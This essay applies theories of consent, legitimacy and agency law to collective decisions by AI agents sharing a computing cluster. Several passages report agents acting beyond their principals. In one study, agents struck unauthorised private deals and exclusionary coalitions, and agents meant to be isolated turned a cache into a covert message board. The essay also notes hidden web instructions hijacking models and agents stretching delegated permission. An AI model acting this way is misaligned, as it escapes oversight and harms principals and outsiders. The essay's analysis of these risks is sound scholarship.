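# Consent, legitimacy and authority in collective decisions made by groups of AI agents

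## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to decide, and to decide rightfully?

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a language model at its core, that pursues a goal over several steps and can take actions as well as answer questions. Companies and researchers increasingly run such agents in groups. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) gives an observer's account of one such group, the AI Village. This public experiment began with four agents and now has 27, which share goals and a group chat. Agents in a group have to settle matters such as who uses a machine first, which version of a program to keep, and what everyone must stop doing. A collective decision is an outcome that some procedure selects for the whole group.

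Political philosophers have long asked when a group's decision binds people who did not want it. Social choice theory studies the rules that turn many individual preferences into one result. The philosophers' question takes an unusual form with AI agents, because software casts the votes or gives the orders, while the gains and losses fall mostly on people and firms who took no part in the decision.

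### Agents and their principals

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The language model plans how to make progress on a task, and the software around it turns the plan into an action, such as running a program or sending a message. The result goes back to the model, and the loop starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. A developer can run many instances of one design at once, and each instance has its own context and behaves as a separate agent.

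A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Computer science and law use the word "agent" differently. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) collects definitions from computer science, including one in which an agent senses its environment and acts on it "in pursuit of its own agenda", with no mention of a principal. In law, an agent always acts for somebody. The legal definition in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) requires the principal to show assent to the agent acting on its behalf and under its control, and the agent to consent. AI agents easily fit the computer science meaning but fit the legal one less well, because it is unclear what it would mean for software to consent.

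Delegation grants limited power to act in the principal's name. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, point out that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own, because it exercises one that the principal already holds. An agent can also pass work on. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that consults a medical agent to answer its user's question, which makes the chatbot a user too. "Coordinator" is a safer word than "principal" for an agent that directs other agents, because it is also acting for someone, though some authors would call the chatbot the medical agent's principal.

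### How a group reaches an outcome

In a vote, each agent submits a choice or a ranking, and a fixed rule turns the ballots into one result. A coordinator is an agent that splits up the work, assigns the parts and combines the results. In bargaining, agents trade offers and concessions until they reach terms that each will accept. A convention is a pattern of behavior that each agent follows because the others do, although nobody decided on it.

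Some votes are hardly collective decisions. In the systems that *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines, a coordinator gives subtasks to other agents and may combine their outputs by voting. If it asks nine copies of a model the same question and takes the most common answer, it is doing roughly what an engineer does when combining readings from nine thermometers. No copy loses anything by being in the minority. A vote is different when the voters act for different principals and the result benefits one principal at another's expense.

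Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, built a test of that second kind. Five coding agents worked on separate programming tasks under private deadlines, with only one shared machine to run anything on. In each round, every agent declared which place in the queue it wanted, how long it wanted the machine, and how many credits it would bid from its budget. It gave its reasons, could message a rival privately, and then voted on the order. A scheduler used the votes to allocate machine time.

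The instructions made the bids the main ground for the decision. Agents that ran on recent large models nevertheless added rules of their own. One proposed to break ties by task number, lowest first, and another later cited this as the group's established practice. With one of the models, GLM-5.3, agents formed coalitions in 27% of rounds, and in none when the researchers gave them no memory of earlier rounds. (Other language models did the sorting of rounds into categories, so the figures are approximate.)

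This matters for any claim that a decision was rightful because of how the group made it. The official procedure was a ballot informed by bids, but the allocation of the machine sometimes also depended on a private deal made an hour earlier. In those cases, a defence of the outcome that appeals only to the ballot leaves out part of how the decision was made.

### Five laboratories and one cluster

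Suppose five laboratories share an overcrowded computing cluster, and each has an agent there to manage its jobs. Four of the agents vote to cap everyone's use. The fifth refuses and keeps submitting jobs as before. What would make the cap binding on the fifth?

If one company owned all five agents, it could instruct them. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance and distinguish it from federated governance and open environments. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules that bind them all. In open environments, no central body has the standing to make rules, and any order comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily. The five laboratories share a machine, so they have presumably agreed to some terms, but the example does not specify whether they agreed that four agents could make rules for the fifth.

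The laboratories may have accepted majority rule when they joined, in which case their consent makes the vote binding. The vote may carry weight by itself, because every agent had an equal say. Following the cap may be the best way for each laboratory to do what it ought to do anyway, which is close to the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Or perhaps nothing makes the vote binding, and the four merely outnumber the one.

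### Power, coercion and authority

The four agents could get their way without having any right to it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* defines power as the ability to get others to act as one wants even when they do not want to, and it works through threats and offers. The four might offer the fifth agent extra hours next month, or coerce it by threatening to flood the queue until its jobs stall. They might also persuade the cluster's operator to configure the scheduler to reject any job above the cap. The fifth agent's compliance would then not be obedience, since it would have no way to disobey.

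A body has de facto authority when others generally obey it because they, or enough of the important ones among them, regard its directions as binding. Thomas Hobbes and the legal theorist John Austin left out these attitudes and thought reliable obedience backed by sanctions was enough. If the fifth agent cuts its use and records that the vote settled the matter, the vote has de facto authority over it, whether or not the other four were entitled to hold the vote.

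Something like this seems to have happened already. Kumar and colleagues recount an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation turned a shared software cache into a message board. They invented markers such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments. Nobody had given the board a right to direct anything, but *The Hermon Moment* (2026) argues that it exerted practical authority, even in resolving conflicts, despite having no unified procedure for forming decisions and no way to hold the collective responsible.

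Legitimate authority is a right to direct others that gives them a duty to comply because they were directed to. If it is unfair to hog a shared machine, the fifth laboratory had a reason to cut back before anyone voted, and the vote might add nothing to that reason. A vote with authority would create a new duty, such as a duty to stop at exactly the figure the four chose, even if another figure would have been just as fair. Philosophers call such duties content-independent because they depend on who issued the directive and how, and much less on what it requires.

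The rightful use of power may also fall short of this. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a liberty to issue and enforce directives, a power to impose duties on others, and a full right to rule, which combines the other two with a claim on the subjects. The usual example of the bare liberty is an army that occupies territory in a just war. The army may be justified in coercing the residents, but they may have no duty to obey it and may be justified in trying to escape. Likewise, in the cluster, whether the operator may throttle the fifth laboratory's jobs is a separate question from whether the fifth must hold back of its own accord.

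### Two senses of "legitimate"

The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in a descriptive sense, in which a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe that it is. In *Politics as a Vocation*, he asked when and why people obey, and found three grounds on which they accept being ruled: long custom, a leader's extraordinary personal gifts, and legality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought the idea useful because belief in a regime's legitimacy produces steadier conduct than self-interest or habit does. Most philosophers use the word in a normative sense, in which legitimacy is what makes a decision, or the power behind it, rightful. A whole population could be mistaken about whether its rulers have legitimacy in this sense.

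A decision can be legitimate in one of the two senses without being legitimate in the other. This happens with people, and it can happen much more easily with AI agents. A developer can write into an agent's prompt that majority votes are final, and the agent may well treat them as final. That one sentence would go some way towards making the votes legitimate by Weber's test, but it would settle very little by the normative test, except perhaps as evidence that the laboratory behind the agent accepts majority rule.

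Memory can have a similar effect without an author. Kozobarich describes how agents in the AI Village repeatedly summarise their own records until only conclusions survive, so an agent starts its next session with a note that an issue is resolved but no record of who resolved it or why. A few summaries might be enough to create something like Weber's long custom, which took generations to form.

"Belief" is probably also the wrong word. Reid and colleagues say that when they describe agents as negotiating or colluding, they mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and do not imply human-like understanding, intent or moral agency. Descriptive legitimacy among agents is best read similarly, as a tendency to comply with a direction because of where it came from. Researchers can measure that tendency, but measuring it does not establish that the source had a right to give the direction.

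### Being right and having the right

Legitimacy also differs from justice, though philosophers disagree about how much. John Rawls held that legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and unjust, but a just one is always legitimate. Philip Pettit separates the two further. For him, justice concerns the social order that a state imposes and legitimacy concerns how the state imposes it, so even a perfectly just order can be illegitimate. Others, including Allen Buchanan, define legitimacy as a minimal form of justice, so on their view a gravely unjust government cannot be legitimate.

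On Pettit's view, four agents might have no right to impose equal shares of the cluster, even if that rule is fair. If all five had agreed to abide by votes, they might be bound even by a crude cap that unfairly left too little of the cluster for the laboratory with the most urgent work.

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) gives the best-known argument for separating the question of who knows best from the question of who should rule. Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but argues that it doesn't follow that they should rule. He calls the contrary inference the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than the patient, yet the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) criticizes the economist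 Bryan Caplan and the suggestion that economists should have more votes because they understand policy better.

The fallacy will be tempting among AI agents because some run on far stronger models than others. Suppose that one of the four has the best forecast of demand on the cluster and has worked out the ideal cap. That is a good reason to listen to it, but the fifth can accept the forecast and still question whether that agent has the authority to impose the cap.

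A wrong decision can also be binding. Estlund argues that when a jury in a properly run trial convicts an innocent person, the jailer still has a duty not to open the cell, at least within limits. A tax that takes somewhat more than is just can bind the taxpayer if a working democracy passed it after open debate. On his account, the jury's verdict binds partly because trials tend to get things right, so a jury that tossed coins would deserve no such deference. Because the procedure's overall record is what matters, a single bad result does not remove its authority.

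### Whose acceptance matters?

The example is ambiguous. The fifth *agent* refuses the cap, and its laboratory may not know. The laboratory may have given firm orders, or it may have been glad of a cap, with the agent reading too much into an instruction to finish the job on time. At least three parties could accept or reject what the group does, and they may disagree.

The agents vote, bargain and comply, but the machine hours and money at stake belong to their principals. Kumar and colleagues found that agents sometimes gave up a better slot to keep a promise to a rival. One justified this by writing that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". This would be admirable in a person, but a principal who never authorised the promise and lost the slot may object. With three of the eight models, agents also formed coalitions that shut others out in 2 to 6% of rounds,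 which moved access from some principals to others without anybody's approval.

The remaining party is everyone outside the arrangement whom the outcome affects, such as a sixth laboratory that hoped to join the cluster or patients waiting for the result of a delayed analysis. The agents and all their principals may be content with a rule that harms outsiders. Kumar and colleagues note that a standing agreement between two agents to take turns resembles bid rotation, a familiar form of collusion in auctions. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a framework for coordination among many agents, records who is affected by a decision separately from who authorised it and who actually made it. Being affected does not automatically give someone a veto, and political theorists have not settled who is entitled to take part when a decision affects people outside the group that makes it.

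All of these theories were written for persons. John Locke began from individuals who are naturally free, and the strongest notion of a right to rule describes a relationship between moral persons who recognise one another as such. It is disputed whether an AI agent can owe a duty or be owed one. *The Hermon Moment* warns against inferring responsibility from autonomous behaviour, and holds that the agents on the OpenAI message board did not become citizens by acting as if they had a social contract. Treating the agents as delegates, whose duties belong to the laboratories that sent them, could reduce the difficulty, but only if the laboratories authorised what their agents did.

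A group can be permitted to coerce others who owe it no duty, as in the case of the occupying army. So even if the fifth agent cannot owe the other four anything, someone still has to decide whether they may cut off its jobs, because the hours it would lose belong to the people in a laboratory.

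## When does consent bind someone to a collective decision?

Few philosophers would deny that the cap on the shared cluster bound the fifth laboratory if it had knowingly agreed to abide by votes. They disagree about whether a vote can bind people who never agreed to anything. Since they wrote about people, it helps to replace the five agents with five researchers. Four have voted for the cap, and the fifth, who can speak for herself, refuses it.

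### Locke's argument from equality

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) contains the classic argument that nobody can rule a person without that person's consent. Locke imagines people in a state of nature, with no government over them. Because they belong to one species and are born with the same faculties, he thinks it evident that none has a natural claim to command the rest. Locke concludes that a person can come under another's political power only by consenting to it. A group may unite under a government without asking outsiders, because those who stay out keep the freedom they had.

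People have a motive to give up some of that freedom. In Locke's state of nature, a moral law already applies to everyone, but it is too general to settle particular quarrels and cannot enforce itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Locke's social contract transfers authority that individuals already have to a government, whereas Hobbes's contract creates that authority. Consent in Locke's theory therefore cannot give a government powers that individuals lack. Locke argues that nobody has arbitrary power over his own life, so nobody can hand such power to a ruler. He requires unanimous consent only at the founding, because joining commits each member to the majority's later decisions.

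Locke holds that a father cannot bind his son, so the founders' consent does not bind people born later. Each child is a subject of no country until he comes of age and consents. Because people consent one at a time, Locke says, they do not notice it and conclude that they were subjects by nature.

Most people remember no such moment, so Locke distinguishes two kinds of consent. Express consent is open and direct, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a raised hand as well as a spoken or written undertaking. Tacit consent is a choice someone makes through conduct, or even silence. Locke thinks people give it by owning land, lodging somewhere for a week or even travelling on the highway. The traveller's duty to obey ends when he leaves the territory, but a person who has expressly joined a commonwealth remains a subject permanently, unless its government collapses or expels him.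 A foreigner who lives quietly under a commonwealth's laws all his life must obey them, but this does not make him a member.

By this standard the fifth researcher tacitly consented to the cluster's rules the first time she logged in. That seems too easy.

### Hume's passenger

In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume accepted part of Locke's account. He wrote that people are so nearly equal in strength and ability that only their own agreement could first have brought them under any authority. But he argued that this agreement is too old to bind anyone now, and that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even in the English Revolution of 1688, which admirers of the contract liked to cite, a majority of seven hundred men chose the new monarch for nearly ten million people, and the state punished those who would not submit. Hume called consent the best and most sacred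 foundation a government could have, but he thought governments had very seldom had it.

He also attacked tacit consent directly. A person can consent only if he thinks that the matter depends on his choice, and people who believe they were born owing allegiance to a prince do not think this. They willingly accept an old dynasty because they already believe that long possession has given it a title to rule, so their willingness could hardly be the source of that title.

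A subject who could leave but stays has not necessarily consented by staying. Hume questions whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is really free to leave. He compares the peasant to a man on a ship who was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off. The man could jump, but staying aboard is no evidence that he accepts the captain's rule.

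### When silence counts

Hume described cases in which tacit consent fails. *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons, 1979) sets out what consent requires. In Simmons's strict sense, a person consents by giving someone else a right to act where normally only the consenter may, and so takes on a duty not to interfere. The person must do this intentionally, knowingly and freely.

Silence can be enough. In Simmons's example a chairman announces that next week's board meeting will take place on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. The members have consented just as fully as if they had shouted "aye", and they now have a duty to come on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions for reading their silence this way:

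1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the members are aware of this.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
3. They can tell when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

Silence would not show consent if custom required every objector to do a back handspring, or if the chairman were also the local magistrate and always jailed dissenters. But a member who keeps quiet out of ordinary awkwardness, because he is nervous of the chairman or wants a lift to the station, has still consented.

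Locke's traveller fails the test because nobody has offered him a choice. Simmons thinks that Locke confused acts that express consent with acts that merely create the same duties consent would have created. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's calls without having agreed to, because it would be wrong to play and ignore them. If using roads and relying on the police creates a duty to obey, fairness or gratitude must explain that duty. Approval isn't consent either, since people can approve of a government they never consented to, or hate one they consented to years ago. Simmons concludes that consent binds only a very small minority of citizens in most modern states.

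Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by reading tacit consent as a lawyer might, as a reasonable presumption that the person did consent, which contrary evidence can defeat. On that reading, the fifth researcher's long use of the cluster would create a presumption that she had consented to the voting procedure, which she could defeat by showing that nobody had told her about it. Her refusal of this particular cap would not be enough to defeat the presumption, because she might have accepted the procedure last year and simply dislike today's result.

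Simmons also rejects Rawls's suggestion that consent to a clearly unjust institution never binds. Rawls compared such institutions to extortion, which voids a promise. Simmons replies that an institution can treat other people unjustly without pressuring me, so my consent to it can still be free. But I may still be right not to act on that consent, because I also have a duty to fight injustice.

### What people would have agreed to

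Edmundson (2011) calls the shortage of actual consent the "problem of massive nonconsent". One response is to ask what people *would* agree to if they were reasonable and had the chance. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin read even Locke this way. She took him to mean that reason settles the terms of the original contract and citizens owe obedience to any government that keeps to them, so their personal consent hardly matters. Simmons thinks this gets Locke wrong. A promise to commit murder does not bind, but a promise to give a friend half of one's income does. It binds because someone made the promise, not because giving money away is permissible. Likewise, consent could be the only source of a citizen's duty to a good government even if consent to a tyrant is void.

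Ronald Dworkin made the standard objection to hypothetical consent in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose that on Monday I would have sold you a painting for $100 because I didn't know its value, and on Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. You cannot make me sell it on Wednesday by pointing out what I would have accepted on Monday.

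Defenders of hypothetical consent can reply that they use the imagined agreement to check whether an arrangement is fair to everyone under it, not to bind people as a signed agreement would. That is a sensible use, but then people seem to be bound because the arrangement is fair, and talk of consent is a way of describing that fairness.

Hypothetical consent has more force in medicine. Doctors treating an unconscious patient use her actual wishes and values to work out what she would have chosen, whereas a hypothetical contract isn't based on any particular person's wishes. The fifth researcher is also conscious and refuses. The other four could tell her, probably correctly, that any reasonable user would accept some cap, but reasonable users might accept any of several caps, so this gives her no duty to respect the particular figure that won the vote. The four would also have to show that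 reasonable users would let a vote pick the figure.

### When it is wrong to refuse

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, tried to keep consent in the picture by another route. His argument for what he calls normative consent runs roughly as follows:

1. Consent can give one person authority over another.
2. Some consent is void, however sincere. Most people think that a man cannot make himself a slave, even if he truly wants to.
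3. Consent therefore has to meet moral standards, as well as express the person's will.
4. Consent theorists set no standards for refusal. Any refusal blocks authority, even one that it was wrong to make.
5. If refusal has to meet moral standards too, a wrongful refusal can be void, and the person is in the same position as if she had consented.
6. Consent would have created authority, so she is under authority.

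A consent theorist can reject the second step by accepting that a man may sell himself into slavery if he is sincere, and Estlund admits that his appeal to symmetry won't persuade anyone who accepts this. For everyone else, he gives the example of a plane crash. A flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and Joe wrongly refuses. On a strict consent theory, his refusal frees him from her authority, though he may have other duties towards the injured. Estlund finds it hard to believe that Joe could escape her authority by being despicable.

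Estlund argues that Joe is under the attendant's authority, rather than only having to follow good advice in an emergency. In his example, she makes a small mistake by sending Joe for bandages when he correctly thinks that they should secure the drinking water first. Unless the stakes were especially high, he should still fetch the bandages, because she is in charge. Since he has this duty even though she is wrong, it comes from her having given the order.

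Estlund sees that the idea cannot apply to every kind of consent. Even if a person is wrong to refuse to let someone touch her, touching her would normally still be wrong. His defenders therefore need to explain why a wrongful refusal still counts in that case but not when someone refuses to accept another's authority.

A more damaging objection is that the argument makes consent redundant. Frank's *Against Normative Consent* (2016) presents this as a dilemma. If Joe already has a duty to obey the attendant, a duty to consent to her authority is superfluous, just as a duty to *consent* not to kill you for pleasure would add nothing to my duty not to do so. If the underlying duty is vaguer, it leaves a choice about how to fulfil it. Someone who owes their neighbours the loan of some garden tool each month may have to agree to lend something, but can choose the hedge trimmer or the spade. Likewise,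 obeying this particular government is only one way to fulfil a vague duty to help bring about order.

Part of this objection can be answered, because a reason can help explain something even when it rests on a deeper reason. If an engineer closes a bridge because it is unsafe, and it is unsafe because the bolts have rusted, the danger is still relevant to her decision. Likewise, the wrongness of refusing could help explain authority even if something else explains why refusing is wrong. The second half of Frank's dilemma remains, and I think it is harder for Estlund to answer. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund also acknowledges Edmundson's point that his own case against a simpler theory without consent relies partly on the burden of proof.

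The fifth researcher would come under the group's authority if she had no acceptable reason to refuse it, for instance if she wanted an unlimited share while relying on the others to limit theirs. But her duty may be only to join *some* fair scheme. If she offers to run all her jobs at night and the other four would lose nothing by it, it is not obvious that she is wrong to refuse the group's authority.

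### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise gain a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. He thought this right, rather than consent, explains why the beneficiaries are bound. In 1964 Rawls gave the principle more definite conditions, which Simmons sets out. The scheme must be just and benefit everyone in it. It must need the cooperation of nearly all of them, with some sacrifice from each, and it must be possible to get the benefit without contributing. Anyone who has *accepted* the benefits then has a duty to do her part.

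Simmons doubts that the scheme has to need nearly everyone's compliance. A town might ban evening lawn watering to keep up the water pressure, even though the pressure would hold if only half the residents complied. The rule would be inefficient, but a resident who watered his lawn while his neighbours' grass turned brown would still be taking advantage of them.

Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people could use this principle to impose debts on others by doing them favours. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult one day a year to entertain the rest with music and stories. You have enjoyed listening at your window. Nozick thought you would not have to give up your day when it came, even if you had benefited, because you might have preferred to have the day and no broadcasts.

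The example works best against a version of the principle in which merely receiving a benefit creates an obligation. Rawls required people to accept the benefit, and someone who fills in a form each week to request a song has more clearly accepted it than someone who hears the music through an open window. This requirement is hard to apply to states because many of their most important benefits, such as defence and public order, reach people whether they want them or not.

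The fifth researcher is closer to the person with the form, since she submits jobs to the machine herself. If the others have been cutting back and her jobs run sooner as a result, she should cut back too. But she would not have this duty on the day of the vote, because she gains nothing from the others' restraint until somebody has held back. The vote matters mainly because everyone learns from it what their part will be. If the cap gives her far too little, she can also appeal to Rawls's requirement that the scheme be just.

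### Duties that nobody takes on

Some duties bind people who have neither agreed to them nor received any benefit. A passer-by must pull a drowning child out of a pond even if he never agreed to. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), counted supporting and complying with just institutions that exist and apply to us among these natural duties. Kant had earlier argued that people are obliged to leave the state of nature and form a civil state. If such duties exist, citizens are not excused from them merely because they never consented.

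A duty to support just institutions that "apply to us" depends on what makes an institution apply to someone. A French resident may have a duty to support just institutions everywhere, but that does not explain why she should pay her taxes to France rather than Denmark. If an institution applies to her only because she joined it or used it, her duty seems to rest on consent or fair play after all. If it applies because it claims to, any four people with a reasonable plan could gain authority over her by announcing that the plan applies to her.

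Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, argues against all views on which authority requires no act by those under it. The paper opens with a group in grave danger, as in a zombie film, whose boldest member takes charge and starts giving the right orders. The others ought to do as she says, but they already had reason to do those things, so it does not follow that she has a right to command them. Her authority isn't needed to explain why they should act, so by Occam's razor the explanation should not assume it. This argument is strong as long as the leader's orders are right. Estlund's flight attendant case is relevant here because Joe is supposed to have a duty to obey the attendant even when her order is mistaken. Someone who does not share that judgment has little reason to believe that the attendant has authority.

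Frank thinks that theories of natural duty also suffer from what he calls the content problem. A general duty to be just does not reliably match the particular things a government orders. If any share from eight to twelve hours a day on the cluster would be fair, the fifth researcher's duty not to take too much does not require her to stop at ten. She would need a further reason to follow the group's choice. One possible reason is that five people cannot share a machine fairly if each follows a different figure, and the others are using ten.

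### Reasons that everyone could accept

Supporters of public justification hold that a rule must be justified to the people it would be enforced on. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls held that citizens may properly coerce one another only under a constitution whose essentials all of them could reasonably be expected to endorse. This resembles hypothetical consent, but Rawls was mainly concerned with the reasons citizens offer one another when they differ deeply about religion and morality. Reasons that persuade only the members of one church cannot justify coercion, even if the church is right.

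*Public Conception of Political Authority* argues that an institution has legitimate authority when it speaks and acts "in our name", which requires its rules to reflect the perspective of the citizens. The citizens then share responsibility for what it does. This gives them a reason to care whether a rule is theirs, even when they like the result.

The four researchers would owe the fifth a reason that she could accept from her position. It would probably be enough to tell her that nobody's jobs are finishing, but they could not tell her that their research matters more than hers unless they could support that claim with a standard she also had reason to accept. If her analysis is urgent and the cap makes no allowance for urgency, she may have an objection that a reasonable person in her place would press, and the four would have to change the rule or answer her. But her refusal alone doesn't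 decide whether she has a duty to comply. For Rawls, that depends on whether the four would be justified in enforcing the cap.

Critics worry about the word "reasonable". If any sincere objection could defeat a rule, the fifth researcher could veto it, and each of the other four could veto every alternative. If only reasonable objections count, somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable, and a majority will be tempted to call only the people who agree with it reasonable. Rawls tied reasonableness to a willingness to propose fair terms and keep to them when others do. This excludes clear free riders, but it helps much less when two people propose different terms that are both fair, which is a common reason for holding a vote.

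### Where leaving is a real option

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates argues that Athens made staying count as consent. Any Athenian who had come of age and seen how the city worked could take his property and go anywhere, so by staying he undertook to obey. Joseph Tussman, a modern consent theorist, agreed that a clear choice of this kind would be enough. He argued that inconvenience is different from necessity, so an unpleasant alternative does not make a choice involuntary.

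Simmons allows that a state could improve the offer, for example by helping poor people to emigrate, but it could not help them take their home, family and friends along. For most people these matter more than the belongings they can take, so leaving may be a small disaster even if the state pays for the journey. Staying may therefore fail Simmons's condition about the consequences of refusing.

Hume's example of the "truest tacit consent" was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. He had somewhere else to live and chose to come. People who join clubs, firms and shared laboratories are often in a similar position. If the fifth researcher joined the cluster under terms that let users set limits by vote, and could run her jobs elsewhere at a modest price, then the cap binds her even though she voted against it. If the terms never mentioned votes, she agreed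 only to share a machine, not to let the other four govern her use of it. And if this is the only machine that can run her programs, her position is much like that of Hume's passenger, who could leave the ship only by jumping overboard.

Few citizens have a choice as good as the foreigner's. Anyone who thinks only consent can create authority must therefore accept that most governments have no authority over most of the people they rule.

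## Whose consent is given when an AI agent agrees to something?

The fifth researcher could speak for herself, but in practice her laboratory's AI agent would accept or refuse the cluster's terms, perhaps while she slept. Law and engineering almost always treat the agent's acceptance as her own, passed on by software. Some philosophers think future systems might also be able to consent on their own behalf.

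### Actors and authors

Thomas Hobbes explained how one person can act for another in "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). He took his terms from the theatre. The actor speaks and acts for someone else, and the author is the person who owns those words and actions. If the author has authorised the actor to make an agreement, it binds the author as if he had made it himself. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) calls this "a fair description of an AI agent".

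On Hobbes's account, an author, the person who authorizes an actor to act for him, is bound only within the commission he gave. If a researcher told her agent to accept any cap of ten hours a day or more and it accepted six, she has agreed to nothing. Anyone who deals with an actor without finding out what authority he has does so at his own risk. If the actor had no authority and the other side knew it would get no assurance except his word, the agreement binds only the actor.

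This last rule does not work for software. A steward who lies about his authority can lose money and his reputation, but an AI agent has nothing to pay with, and Hobbes denied that inanimate things could be authors. An agreement outside the agent's authority would therefore bind nobody, and the other four laboratories might have given up hours for nothing.

### What agency law adds

Modern agency law gives the other side more protection. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of US common law, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has told or shown it, that the principal wants it to act that way. It has apparent authority when the other side reasonably believes it is authorized and that belief can be traced to something the principal did.

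Suppose the laboratory registered its agent with the cluster as its scheduling representative, but privately told the agent never to go below ten hours. The other four know about the registration but not the limit. Under apparent authority, they could probably hold the laboratory to six hours. The laboratory would then be bound by something it never agreed to, for a reason closer to fairness than to consent. It put the agent in a position where others would rely on it, and it could have told them about the limit. An agent's own claim to speak for a laboratory would not be enough, because the laboratory would have done nothing to make anyone believe it.

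These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, since the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. US electronic commerce law applies more directly. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) cites section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, for the rule that contracts formed by electronic agents bind the human principal even if the principal is unaware of them. The section itself is a little narrower. It allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions, so the laboratory could not avoid the contract merely because everyone was asleep. It does not settle whether the laboratory owes what its agent accepted against instructions.

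Many disputes would be about what the instructions meant. A human agent must make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants, and sometimes has to ask. *Governing AI Agents* discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, without saying which platform to use or how to find customers. "Get our jobs finished by Friday" is just as open, because it might authorise the agent to accept a cap, or to trade away next month's hours, or neither.

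The law also limits when agents can pass their work on. According to *Governing AI Agents*, an agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal's words or actions give it reason to believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. The appointing agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. AI agents create subagents for ordinary work, and they cannot pay compensation for what those subagents do. If the researcher did not know that her agent would pass the negotiation on, the subagent has only a weak claim to speak for her.

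Her permission may not be enough even for her own agent. Pattison and colleagues report that a standard is forming in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that would require authorisation from both the user and the platform, though the court has so far issued only a preliminary injunction. They want a strong presumption that people may send an agent wherever they are entitled to go themselves. For now, a cluster operator that bans agents would have a good case for turning hers away.

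### Proving who authorised what

Hobbes expected people to ask an actor for proof of his authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a digital form of that proof. It extends OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a calendar service read someone's airline bookings without having their password. The user first logs in to a service that vouches for people's identities online, and registers her agent there. Three linked records, called tokens, then do the work:

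1. The user's ID token identifies her.
2. The agent's ID token describes the software, and can include its known limitations.
3. The delegation token, which she signs, refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires, or where others can check whether she has revoked it.

A service can verify all three before it deals with the agent. Together they would show that the researcher granted a certain permission, though not that she understood it. South and colleagues want strict, machine-readable rules for what an agent may open or use, because a language model may misread a phrase such as "sensitive data" or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A model could translate the researcher's plain words into such rules for her to check. But if the system asks for her approval too often, she may develop "prompt fatigue" and approve everything without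 reading it.

Some permissions require more than one person's consent. Agency law allows several coprincipals to appoint one agent, and a laboratory whose three senior researchers share its machine hours could require two of them to approve before the agent trades any away. Group delegation requires *n* of *m* principals to approve. The laboratory registers the *m* approvers and sets *n*. Each approver who agrees signs the same text, and the cluster accepts the delegation once it counts valid signatures from *n* different approvers.

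Both approvers have to sign the same terms. If one signs for a cap of eight hours and the other for ten, they have not agreed on either. The system should also count the approvals again just before the agent acts. Otherwise the agent could go ahead after one approver has withdrawn.

If *n* is one, any of the three can give away hours that belong to all of them. If *n* equals *m*, everyone has a veto, and Hobbes thought that a body of representatives with such vetoes was often "mute", especially in wartime. Any rule of this kind treats silence as refusal, which is a sensible default for giving up hours but less sensible for stopping a job that is damaging the machine.

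### One permission, three agents

Even when a person's permission is genuine, agents can stretch it beyond what the person agreed to as they pass it on. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) gives a household example. A resident tells the robot that runs her home to "keep the house tidy". This hub robot assigns the kitchen to a cleaning robot and tells it to arrange with a delivery robot to dispose of expired items. Each step is a fairly reasonable reading of the one before, but most people who ask for a tidy house do not think they have agreed to have their belongings thrown away.

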